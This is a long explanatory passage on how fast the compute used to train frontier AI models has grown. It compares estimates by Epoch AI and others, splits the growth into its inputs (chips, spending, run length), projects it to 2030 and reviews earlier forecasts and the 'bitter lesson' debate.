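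Sevilla and colleagues suggest that either a single trend slowed after 2017 or a separate group of large-scale models split off in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. They prefer the second explanation, partly because the single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017 and partly because the large projects had unusual budgets. By outside estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and GPT-3 about $4.6 million. If they are right, OpenAI fitted one line through both ordinary models and the first few large-scale ones, which made it steeper than the trend in ordinary models.

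Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. They chose this threshold to match the large models they had already picked out by eye. Lowering it to 0.54 added 12 models and lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact cut-off matters little. It is less clear whether there were really two groups of models, and they write that they are "not confident in the distinction".

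The doubling time of about 10 months for large-scale models was estimated from only 16 models, with a 95 percent interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. Two of the largest, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, came near the start of the period. An unusually high point flattens a fitted line if it falls near the start and steepens it if it falls near the end, so the same few runs helped make growth look very fast in the 2018 analysis and rather slow in the 2022 one.

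### How the choice of models changes the rate

The worked example fitted only the models that set a record, which might suit someone interested in the most powerful AI. Sevilla and colleagues caution against this because expensive one-off projects can dominate the line. When they tried it for 2016 to 2022 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, there were seven record-setters, and the interval for growth ran from about 2x to 40x a year. Removing those two raised the number of record-setters to nine, because later models that had used less compute now counted as records, and narrowed the interval to between 2x and 4x.

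In 2024, with more than three times as many estimates, Epoch AI replaced the large-scale group with a simpler one, made up of models that were among the ten largest by compute when they were released. An unusually large run then takes only one of the ten places, instead of excluding every later model until a larger one appears. The choice of ten makes little difference, since every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth of between 5.1x and 5.5x a year from 2010 to May 2024. The older definition gives 3.7x on the same data.

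Training compute for notable models as a whole grew by 4.1x a year over the same period. Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model resemble those of Sevilla and colleagues, but a model can also qualify by being widely used in a product. Training compute for notable language models grew faster, by 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024.

Taking 9.5x a year as the pace of the whole frontier would have been a serious mistake, because language models started small and spent a few years catching up with the largest models of other kinds. GPT-1 used 1.8 x 10^19 FLOP in 2018, when the largest runs were already hundreds of times bigger. Catch-up growth can last only until the gap closes. Around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, the biggest language models reached the frontier, and growth in the ten largest slowed to 5.0x a year.

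Fitting a single product line is riskier still. Epoch AI fitted OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone and got 10.9x a year, but with only five models the 90 percent interval ran from 4x to 63x. Fitting all of OpenAI's top models gave 5.3x. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. A company's newest flagship need not be its largest run, so a trend fitted to flagships can miss both the largest runs and the pauses in growth.

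The choice of period matters as much as the choice of models. Epoch AI's central estimate for notable models released after February 2022 was 4.4x a year, close to the longer trend, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, so two years of data could not rule out a severe slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

A longer period makes a bend in the trend easier to detect. Epoch AI compared a straight line with one that changes slope once, using a score that penalises the extra flexibility, since a bent line will always fit at least as well. Among the ten largest models, the bent line scored better in every bootstrap sample. Growth slowed to about 4.2x a year between late 2016 and mid-2019. That result excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the later rate to 3.3x. The slowdown therefore seems well supported, but its size depends on whether those two models are included.

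### The current figures

Two growth rates for training compute are in common use at the end of 2026. Epoch AI gives 5x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x, for the largest language models since 2020, meaning those that ranked in the top five by compute when they came out. Our World in Data gives about 4.3x a year for all notable models since 2010.

The 4.3x rate covers notable AI research and products in general, including protein models, weather models and image generators, many of which use far less compute than the leaders. The 5x rate covers only the few leading developers of language models. It is also measured from 2020, when the top language models were still catching up with the largest training runs of other kinds, which probably raises it somewhat.

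Small differences between figures for the same group of models are unimportant. Epoch AI's page on notable models gives 4.4x a year in its headline and 4.7x (with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x) in its results table, which correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months. Adding or correcting a few dozen models could easily account for the difference.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
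|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 2012 to 2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
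| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at release | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Our World in Data | Notable models | Since 2010 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |

Errors in single estimates have little effect on long trends. Suppose a change in counting methods made every recent estimate twice as high as it should be, while the oldest estimates were correct. Over 16 years, this would add only about 0.02 orders of magnitude per year, turning a true growth rate of 4.3x per year into 4.5x. The same error would distort a trend measured over a single year much more.

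### Has the record slowed?

The latest record suggests that growth may have dropped below 5x a year. Grok 4 used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 x 10^26 in September 2026. The record therefore grew 1.9x in 14 months, or about 1.7x a year. At 5x a year, it would have reached about 3.3 x 10^27 FLOP.

Fourteen months is a short time, however, and the compute record rises in jumps. After GPT-3 came out in May 2020, the next model in Epoch AI's list to use more compute was AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which came more than 14 months later and used only 1.2 times as much. It would have been wrong to conclude then that the trend had ended, because GPT-4 raised the record to nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute by March 2023. In the 14 months from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 3, by contrast, the record grew sevenfold.

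The estimates are also too rough for one pair of models to support much of a conclusion. Even if both figures are in Epoch AI's best confidence class, each is within a factor of three of the true value only 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the ratio between the figures is within a factor of about 4.7 of the true ratio 90 percent of the time. The true increase could then be anywhere from 0.4x to 9x, which includes the expected 6.5x.

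Over a longer period, the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record grew 45-fold, or about 3x a year. At 5x a year it would have grown 280-fold. But the figure for GPT-4 is a speculative estimate that may be off by a factor of 31 either way, so the true rate could be almost anything between 1x and 8x a year.

GPT-3 is a better starting point because OpenAI published the numbers behind its compute. Epoch AI showed in 2024 that growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would have predicted later records. At those rates, compute would have reached 1 to 3 x 10^25 FLOP by the date of GPT-4, which used about 2 x 10^25, and 4 to 8 x 10^25 by the date of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used about 5 x 10^25.

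The same test can be carried forward to the later records:

| Model | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.2 x 10^26 | 6.2 x 10^26 | 3.5 x 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 3.7 x 10^26 | 1.2 x 10^27 | 5.0 x 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9 x 10^27 | 7.9 x 10^27 | 9.4 x 10^26 |

Grok 3 and Grok 4 fall inside the predicted range. GPT-6 Astra is the first of these records to fall below it, at half the lower prediction and an eighth of the higher one. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the record grew 3.6x a year. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is wrong by a factor of three, the rate is still between 3.0x and 4.3x, because the error is spread over more than six years.

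Starting from GPT-3 may slightly understate the growth rate, since GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as the previous record. Starting four months earlier from Meena, a Google chatbot that used about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP, gives 3.9x a year, which is still short of 5x.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra holds the record. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. Most of the largest runs in 2018 were described in papers, but a developer can now train the largest model in the world without giving outsiders enough information to estimate its compute. Missing figures can make a record based on public estimates too low but not too high, and the shortfall will grow if developers become more secretive.

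Unofficial estimates are higher for some other 2026 models. One guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the record passed 10^27 FLOP in 2026, but it was still only 2.6 times Grok 4's compute. To match growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 to September 2026, some developer would have needed to train a model with 2.5 times as much compute as Mythos 5.

Counting large models is another way to test for a slowdown, and it depends less on any single run. Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and by September 2025 Epoch AI's list contained three such models. But a count below 30 would be hard to interpret, because it would omit models without a published or estimated compute figure.

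The public evidence therefore suggests that the record has grown by 3x to 4x a year since 2020, but more slowly since mid-2025. The slowdown may turn out to be a pause. The 5x figure still fairly describes growth among the five largest language models over the same years, but it is too high for the record. A rise of ten orders of magnitude would take about 21 years at 3x a year and 14 at 5x.

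## Projecting the growth forward

The simplest projection extends the fitted line. At 5x a year, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 x 10^26 FLOP in September 2026 becomes nearly 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2030. But this projection doesn't account for whether anyone could buy and power enough chips for such a run. A better method is to split the growth into its inputs, estimate how much each can grow, and multiply the results.

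### Splitting the growth

The hardware and cost methods for estimating the compute of a single training run can also be used to project growth. In the hardware method, compute grows when developers use more chips, use faster chips or train for longer. In the cost method, it grows when they spend more or get more operations per dollar.

Epoch AI gives most of the current rates:

| Input | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
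|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 1.4x | 0.15 |
| Cost of a run | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 0.40 |

Multiplying the growth in training cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 x 1.49, or 5.2x a year, which is close to the 5x trend for the largest language models. Multiplying by the growth in run length as well would give 7.3x, but that counts run length twice, because a longer run already costs more.

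If training compute grows 5x a year and runs lengthen 1.4x a year, the computing power in use at any one time must grow 3.6x a year. That growth can come from more chips or faster ones, and the mix changes over time. According to Transformer, leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. GPT-6 Astra used about four times as many chips, each with about eight times the peak speed, for a combined increase of about 32x. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two models differ by 45x. Longer training, better utilisation or additional chips could account for the remaining 1.4x.

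Faster chips therefore contributed more than extra chips to the growth between these two models. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, attributes most of the growth since 2018 to using more chips at once.

Chip performance per dollar also grows less steadily than a single annual rate implies. Epoch AI found that it rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A projection from either period alone would have been badly wrong. The 90 percent interval for growth over the whole period is 36 to 66 percent a year.

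The 1.49x figure also excludes gains from using shorter numbers, because Epoch AI multiplies each operation by its number of bits. Training compute counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore get a one-time doubling, approximately, of FLOP per dollar on top of the 1.49x.

### How long a run can last

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An early start allows a longer run, but it commits the developer to the chips and algorithms of that day. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor G each year. A run of T years that must end on a fixed date is then worth

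T x G^(-T)

in relative terms, and this is greatest when T = 1 / ln(G). With algorithms improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x, G is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI reaches the same central figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also finds that the largest language models' training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

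The value of a training run falls gradually past the optimum of about nine months. By the formula, a one-year run is worth 94 percent as much as the best run but uses the chips for 40 percent longer. A two-year run is worth less than half as much as the best run. Developers will probably lengthen runs more and more slowly before they stop, as each extra month adds less.

If training runs stopped getting longer while the chips available to each run kept growing as before, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. If GPT-6 Astra's run lasted between 90 and 124 days, there is room for one more two- to threefold increase in run length.

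### A run's share of the chips

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Spending figures suggest the same rate, because the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year while performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year, and multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5.

Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking more of it:

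growth of a run = growth of supply x growth of the run's share x growth of run length

Once training runs stop getting longer, if the compute used by a leading run grows 5x a year while the supply grows 2.5x, the run's share of the supply must double every year. *AI in 2030* put that share at about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. Five doublings would raise it to 80 percent, and a sixth would require more than all installed capacity.

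The practical limit comes much sooner, because several companies compete for chips and each needs them for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million of these, or 11 percent. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips equaled about 250,000 H100s, which is 15 percent of OpenAI's total and 1.6 percent of the world's.

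These shares give a rough idea of how much larger a training run could be with the existing chip supply. If OpenAI gave half its chips to one run, the run could be 3.4 times as large. If OpenAI's share of the world's chips rose to 30 percent, the run could be another 2.8 times as large. Together, these changes would allow a bit less than a tenfold increase. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless they also lasted longer.

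OpenAI is already using some of this room. Its computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and that their compute keeps growing 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. To keep growing at 4x after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

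Giving half of a company's chips to one run would also be hard. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that tying up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needs them to serve customers and run experiments. Setting chips aside may get harder as customer demand grows. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3x to 4x.

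### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest recent case of a developer choosing not to train a larger model. Epoch AI explains the choice with illustrative costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only another $4 million. With the reasoning methods of late 2024, the cheaper option helped at least as much. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, which would cut the total in this example from $202 million to $22 million.

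OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable tasks take time to design. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

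Chips were also scarce. According to You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them.

The small base matters for anyone reading the trend. Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units and post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites as one estimate:

| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
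|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

In the first four months, post-training compute grows tenfold but total compute rises by only 9 percent, so the trend in total compute would look flat while models were improving quickly. By the end of the year, post-training makes up most of the total, and another tenfold increase would need nearly ten times as many chips. Post-training growth that needs few extra chips can therefore interrupt a trend dominated by pre-training, but it cannot replace that trend for long. Epoch AI did not expect this fast growth to last much more than a year.

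In September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that growth would return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. The GPT-6 prediction was right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The return to trend is less clear, since GPT-6 Astra used only 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4 had 14 months earlier.

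You's forecast also included no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just below that level, too close to settle whether he was right. If the unofficial figure of 1.3 x 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is correct and mostly covers pre-training, he was too cautious by at least a few months.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several researchers estimated how long OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time could last. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) started from the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which he put at about $10 million including trial runs. He assumed that a technology company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment and the US government up to $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, but chips were getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so nearly all the growth had to come from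 higher spending.

An increase from $10 million to $20 billion is 3.3 orders of magnitude. Carey calculated that companies could follow the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 or 6. Much cheaper specialised hardware might extend this to 10 years.

Carey's calculation contains a small error. The growth in cost is the yearly growth in compute minus the yearly fall in chip prices, both in orders of magnitude. For the growth in compute, he used 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, instead of its inverse, 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The correct range for companies is 3.5 to 4.2 years. The error hardly matters here because compute grew close to tenfold a year, which makes the two numbers nearly equal.

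Carey was right that the trend could not last, and he presented his dates as upper limits. Growth stalled almost at once, although Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years, a forecast Carey thought bold. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Even Grok 4, five years later, cost only around $500 million, far below his limit for companies.

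*AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also extended the 3.4-month doubling trend, using the prices Google charged for its own AI chips. On that projection, the largest training run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the US economy produces in a year. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

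They ran the same test on the number of chips and found that by December 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. That date relied on an estimate that Nvidia sent about 28 million GPUs to data centres each year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) cites a report of 2.64 million for 2022, about a tenth as many. Yet with a doubling time of 3.4 months, a tenfold error moves the date by less than a year. If compute grew 5x a year, the same error would move the date by 1.4 years, and at 2.5x a year, by 2.5 years, so projections of slower growth need better estimates of the limits.

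Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. On their trendline, a run in March 2023 would have used about 80 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. They were less accurate about what would come next. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and they described communication between chips as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example of a very large run used 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 20 times as many, and the compute used in the largest training run has grown 3x to 4x a year since 2020.

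Projecting compute forward from AlphaGo Zero with a 3.4-month doubling time, without looking at the inputs, would have greatly overestimated GPT-6 Astra's compute. The 107 months between the two models allow 31.5 doublings, which would have raised AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 x 10^23 FLOP to about 5 x 10^32, roughly half a million times what GPT-6 Astra used. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent utilisation, that run would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. AlphaGo Zero is a high starting point, well above Lohn and Musser's trendline. Extending that trendline instead gives about 9,000 times GPT-6 Astra's compute.

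Both studies found the latest date at which the trend could end. They could not show whether it would end sooner, because that depended on what developers found worth paying for.

### Power, chips and data to 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates the largest run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 x 10^29 |
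| Power spread over many US sites | 2 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 x 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^32 |
| Delays within the training run | 3 x 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit arises because each update of the weights takes a minimum time, however many chips share the work, and larger models need more updates in sequence. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 x 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The ranges are wide, partly because Epoch AI had to guess how much of the national supply one company could get.

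If training compute grows 4x a year, a run of 2 x 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030 implies one of about 5 x 10^26 FLOP in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is somewhat ahead of that path. *AI in 2030* made a higher projection, a 1,000-fold increase over the largest models of 2025, using clusters that would cost about $200 billion, an amount that Carey had treated as the most a government could spend.

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest datasets known in 2024. If a developer increases the model's size in the same proportion, as is usual for efficient training, compute rises by a factor of 30 x 30, or 900. The supply of text therefore limits a training run to about 8 x 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could raise this limit about tenfold. Synthetic data could raise it further, although nobody knows how widely it will help.

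Data centre construction has since sped up. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. The whole site, running for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, could complete a training run of about 4 x 10^27 FLOP. That is four times the size of GPT-6 Astra's run and much larger than any known model's.

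According to PC Gamer, OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Using all of them for as long as the last run would raise training compute to about 4 x 10^27 FLOP.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so construction plans also indicate how large sites will be in early 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That would be a 2.5-fold increase over Colossus 2 in about 14 months, whereas the trend of doubling every seven months would give a fourfold increase. Unless someone builds a larger site unusually fast, growth at single sites is about to slow, and developers will have to train across several sites to stay on trend.

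AI developers are still increasing their spending on compute. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter, after growth of 4x a year. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing it.

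### Two projections to 2030

The two projections start from GPT-6 Astra. In one, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year, faster than the chip supply, so developers keep raising their share of the chips. In the other, it grows 2.5x a year, the same rate as the chip supply.

| End of year | At 5x a year (FLOP) | At 2.5x a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 x 10^27 | 3 x 10^27 |
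| 2028 | 4 x 10^28 | 8 x 10^27 |
| 2029 | 2 x 10^29 | 2 x 10^28 |
| 2030 | 10^30 | 5 x 10^28 |

By the end of 2030 the results differ by a factor of 20. To keep growing at 5x a year, training compute would need to make up that factor through longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips. By the estimates above, the share could grow by a bit less than ten times and run length by about three times, or nearly 30 times combined. Growth of 5x a year is therefore just about possible until the end of 2030, but it would use up most of the room for increasing both, and growth would then have to slow towards the growth rate of the chip supply.

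In 2030, the run would need about 120 million H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilisation, even if it were spread over 8.6 months. If chips' energy efficiency keeps growing 1.28x a year, as it has since 2010, these chips would draw about 44 gigawatts, close to the top of Epoch AI's range for a run spread over many US sites. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both the number of chips and the power. The run would be five times larger than the one Epoch AI judged likely to be possible, and about 12 times larger than the text on the web could support.

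The 5x projection puts the largest training run at 4 x 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. The projection would fail if no run had passed about 10^28 FLOP by then. This lower threshold allows for an estimate that is too low by a factor of three, and leaves a little room for record runs arriving at uneven intervals. There could be a warning by the end of 2027, if neither OpenAI nor a rival had trained a model on several hundred thousand Blackwell chips or their equivalent.

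Even growth of 2.5x a year, which is modest by comparison, assumes that chip sales keep up their present pace for four more years. The world's stock would then reach about a billion H100-equivalents by the middle of 2030. With the same gains in efficiency, that stock would draw around 360 gigawatts, about three-quarters of the average output of all US power stations in 2023. *AI in 2030* projects that AI's electricity use will grow much more slowly, at about 1.6x a year. With the efficiency gains, that is enough for computing power to grow only about 2x a year.

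*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, predicts a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, when text data also runs out. A growth rate of 5x a year would fall to about 1.5x to 1.7x, roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped rising.

Chip sales are therefore the sign to watch for the 2.5x projection. The projection would prove too high if the computing power of chips sold grew by less than 2x a year through 2027, even with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, included. Epoch AI already sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. The projection would prove too low if a training run passed about 2 x 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, because a developer could reach that size only by taking a much larger share of the world's chips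 or training for much longer.

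## Judging how much compute contributed to general-purpose learning

Training compute has grown nearly two-billion-fold, from about 5 x 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet in 2012 to 9.4 x 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. Over the same years, general-purpose learning, which gets its abilities from data with little task knowledge built in, became the dominant approach in almost every part of AI. It is hard to tell how much of its success came from compute, because better methods also gave developers more reason to buy compute, and datasets grew at the same time.

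A clean test of how much hardware and software each contributed would run old methods on new machines and new methods on old ones. Researchers have done this for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that solvers from 2019 on machines from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on machines from 2019, which suggests that software and hardware contributed about equally. Nobody has done the same for the largest AI models, since training a 2012 design with GPT-6 Astra's compute would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce a model that nobody needs. The evidence comes instead from history, statistics on published models and small experiments.

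### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton holds that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. His argument has four steps:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a research project.
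2. Researchers still tend to build their own knowledge into their systems, because it helps in the short term.
3. Those systems eventually stop improving, and their complexity makes it harder to use more computation.
4. The breakthrough comes from search or learning, which seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search with special hardware, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern 20 years later, but its programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is.

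In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, some entries used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entries based on hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that treat speech as a chain of hidden states and do much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. Sutton's fourth case is computer vision.

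Go is better evidence for learning than chess, because Go programs learned to evaluate positions from their own games. The 1997 chess program did little learning, and people wrote most of the rules it used to score positions. Compute replaced human judgement about which moves to examine, but much less of the judgement about what makes a position good.

Sutton also chose fields where he already knew which approach had won. Two of the four are board games, whose exact rules let a computer easily play millions of practice games. The essay offers no way to predict how much computation a problem will need. Someone who accepted its argument in 1997 would still not have known that computers would take another 20 years to master Go.

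The first step has held up, though in an unexpected way. Training compute rose by 9.3 orders of magnitude from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra. If performance per dollar improved by 1.49x a year throughout, cheaper computation explains only about 2.4 of them. Most of the rest came from developers choosing to spend more, which they kept doing because earlier runs had produced useful models. The success of learning therefore caused some of the growth in compute.

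### What people still design

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the celebrated successes of learning all needed a great deal of human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. People chose the network's architecture and training method, and they collected and labelled the images. Brooks considered a label another way of building in knowledge.

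Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, the type that AlexNet used. It applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, because an object can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

A rough calculation supports him. Each unit in AlexNet's first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which is 363 numbers. If each unit took input from the whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, its input would be 150,528 numbers and it would need about 400 times as much arithmetic. At 4.4x a year, compute takes about four years to grow that much. The network would also need many more examples to learn that a cat in the corner is the same as a cat in the middle.

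Brooks also pointed to failures, such as a network trained for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People wouldn't do that, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting, which the network had not learned from tens of millions of training images.

Since 2019, some of the human design that Brooks described has become less important. Many vision models now use the transformer, which has less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. Language models are pre-trained on raw text without labels. But human work has returned in the preparation of data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including tasks and environments for reinforcement learning.

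Brooks was also right that the largest models would become too expensive for university departments. He called this unsustainable and expected the slowing of Moore's law to make it worse. So far, higher spending has more than made up for the slowdown.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less than they first seem to. Sutton objects to building in the contents of human thought and wants people to build "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Most of what Brooks lists is the design of those methods. The history is therefore good evidence that learning can replace hand-coded knowledge of a task, but people designed the learner each time. Clune infers that learning will also replace human design of the learner, which goes beyond this evidence.

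### Computer vision as a test case

Computer vision shows the change most clearly, and Clune divides its history into three stages:

| Stage | What people designed | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded vision, in the early decades of AI | The whole program | Nothing |
| Hand-made features with learning on top | The features | How to combine the features |
| End-to-end networks, from about 2012 | The architecture, the learning rule and the labelled data | The features and how to combine them |

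In the second stage, researchers wrote procedures that turned an image into a list of useful measurements. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) picks out distinctive points and produces a description of the edges around each that changes little when the object is rotated or appears at a different size. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) divides the image into small cells and records which way the edges in each cell run. A learning algorithm then learned which combinations of measurements indicated an object such as a pedestrian.

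AlexNet learned its features directly from pixels. It trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, its five best guesses did not include the right label for about 15 percent of the photographs, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

The main algorithmic idea, the convolutional network, was already old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. Compute and data had grown enormously since then, which suggests that earlier networks had lacked enough of both.

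But algorithms had improved too. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network at its original size but with a modern loss function, optimiser and regularisation (techniques that stop a network from memorising its examples). Ho and colleagues report that these changes cut the error rate by 60 percent, so better training methods would have helped even with a network as small as LeCun's.

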